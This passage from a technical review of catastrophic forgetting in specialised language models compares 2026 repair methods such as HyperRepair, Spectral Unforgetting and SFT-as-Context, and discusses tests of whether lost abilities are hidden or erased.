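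Some details of the experiment weaken this argument. The 100 examples were carefully selected from the 18,000 and repeated 128 times, so the total amount of training was similar in each case. The similar scores therefore show that more varied examples added little, but they do not show how little training was enough. Qwen3-32B, which still had the ability, wrote the tool-using part of every example, so the repair data contained exactly the behaviour the prover had lost. The training and test formats were also less different than the paper suggests. It contrasts XML-style calls in training with JSON calls in the test, but its printed training prompt specifies a JSON object between XML tags.

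Suppression is still the more likely explanation for much of the recovery. The examples used only one search function with one text field, so the prover could learn little from them about making several calls at once or using functions in Java. It could probably still read a function's description and fill in the details, but no longer tended to make calls.

### Three repairs compared

Other repairs published in 2026 also start from a finished specialised model but use different information. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network that corrects the specialised model's last internal state before it chooses each token. A gate turns the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the domain. Normally, each specialised model would need its own side network, trained on general questions with answers. Tang and colleagues instead train a second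 network to generate the side network's weights from the differences between the specialised and base models' internal states on 150 general prompts. A new specialised model can then be repaired without further training.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) use only the weights of the two models and no data. They split the change in each weight matrix into separate directions and discard those below a cut-off size, which for a square matrix is about 2.9 times the median. They then add what remains to the base model's weights. They reason that the large directions carry the new task, while the many small ones are noise from training that disturbs other abilities.

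The method in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses the specialised model and the base model without changing either. The specialised model answers the question, then the base model reads the question and that answer and writes the final reply. The next table gives one result for each method, in percent.

| Repair | General test | Base model | Specialised model | Repaired |
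|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperRepair | Average of 15 benchmarks, six specialised models | 60.2 | 49.6 | 56.2 |
| Spectral Unforgetting | GSM8K, Qwen3.5-4B trained on medical questions | 93.0 | 1.1 | About 82 |
| SFT-as-Context | IFEval, average of eight coding models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |

The methods cannot be ranked from these rows because the models, the tests and the size of the original loss all differ. All three methods kept most of the specialist gain. HyperRepair retained 99.5% of the specialised models' scores in their own domains, and Spectral Unforgetting retained 97.3% on average. With SFT-as-Context, the coding models averaged 53.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the specialised models alone and 20.1% for their base models.

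For a company that only wants good answers, running two models in turn may be the simplest choice, though it requires generating two replies to every question. But good answers from this method can't be used to judge what the specialised model still stores, because the base model writes the final reply and never lost the ability.

A similar objection applies to Spectral Unforgetting. The repaired weights are the base model's weights plus part of the change made by specialisation, so the arithmetic could have come back from the base model instead of from anything that survived in the specialised one. On GSM8K, plain averaging with the base model undid 92% of the damage, compared with 88% for Spectral Unforgetting. The result does show that a model can have most of the medical gain and most of its arithmetic at once, so learning medicine did not require the collapse to 1.1%.

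Abro and Tahir discard the small directions of the weight change, whereas the experiment with OLMo restored old facts by removing the largest one. The two findings are hard to reconcile if a single mechanism causes all forgetting, but they may describe different situations. When a model learns hundreds of similar facts, the largest direction may be a shift towards the new answers. When a model trains on a task such as medical questions, that direction may carry much of the task itself. This explanation fits the drop in OLMo's recall of the invented people, from 90% to 40%, when the largest direction was removed. Applying both edits to the same models would test this explanation.

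HyperRepair's average includes some new learning. The side networks learn from general questions with answers, and on some tests the repaired models outscored their base models. A Qwen model specialised in classifying contract clauses scored 53.8% on one benchmark before the repair and 65.4% after it. Its base model scored 51.4%, so the specialised model had no loss to recover from. A Llama model specialised in the same task fell from 36.6% to 0% on HumanEval and recovered only to 14.6%. Averaging the two kinds of result makes the repair look more like a return to the original state than it was.

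### Whether a repair by retraining proves that the ability survived

When a repair involves training on data, a better score afterwards may mean that the training uncovered an old ability or that it taught the ability again. The biography experiment distinguishes these explanations because training on the other questions cannot reveal the answers to its test questions.

That kind of test does not always bring lost answers back, which makes it more informative when it does. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method for deliberately removing facts from a language model. After removing facts about five topics, its researchers retrained the model on the questions from two of them and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000, compared with at least 96% for the invented people. In another test, they removed the facts behind 20 questions on one topic.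 Retraining on up to ten of those questions brought back at most one of the other answers. Such results do not prove that the facts are gone, since some other prompt or kind of training might still recover them.

Skills are harder to test in this way than facts. A model that learns to call one function for the first time may well be able to call others, because the rules are much the same. We would therefore expect success with unfamiliar functions whether the training taught the skill or recovered it. Comparing the prover with a model that never had the skill would help distinguish the two. If 100 Lean examples gave such a model much lower scores than the prover's 83.8%, that would be good evidence that the prover had kept something. Chung and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

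Whether a lost ability is erased or only hidden may also depend on how long the specialist training lasted. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the models could still interpret the missing rules long after they had stopped producing them, but eventually this ability declined too. So even if a model recovers an ability after short specialist training, a model trained much longer on the same text may not.

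The amount of information that a model takes from the repair data offers another way to tell the cases apart. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it with the same code lengths that Lin and colleagues used to explain forgetting:

excess description length = (total bits for the training answers, each encoded before the model learns from it) − (number of answers × average bits per test answer after training)

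Suppose two models both fail a test at first, needing 10 bits per answer, and both end up needing 2. The first reaches 2 bits after 20 examples and stays there, so its excess over that final level is 20 × 8 = 160 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, with an average excess of 4 bits each, or 40,000 bits. Their scores before and after are the same, but the second model had to take in 250 times as much information. We would expect this if the first model already had the ability and the second had to learn it.

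Restoring an ability with a small number of bits does not prove that it was only hidden. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes identify the correct rule among many, so teaching a simple skill from scratch may also take few bits. Models also improve quickly at first by learning the answer format, and this improvement has to be counted separately from any gain in ability. This matters for the prover because its repair examples taught it a format for calls as well as the habit of making them.

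A developer could use the biography design on a real specialised model, with questions about general facts that the base model gets right and the specialised model now gets wrong. The developer would train the specialised model for one pass on half of these questions and test it on the other half. The score would show how much knowledge had only been hidden. Repeating this with facts that the base model never knew would show how much of that score comes from guessing and from learning the form of the answers.
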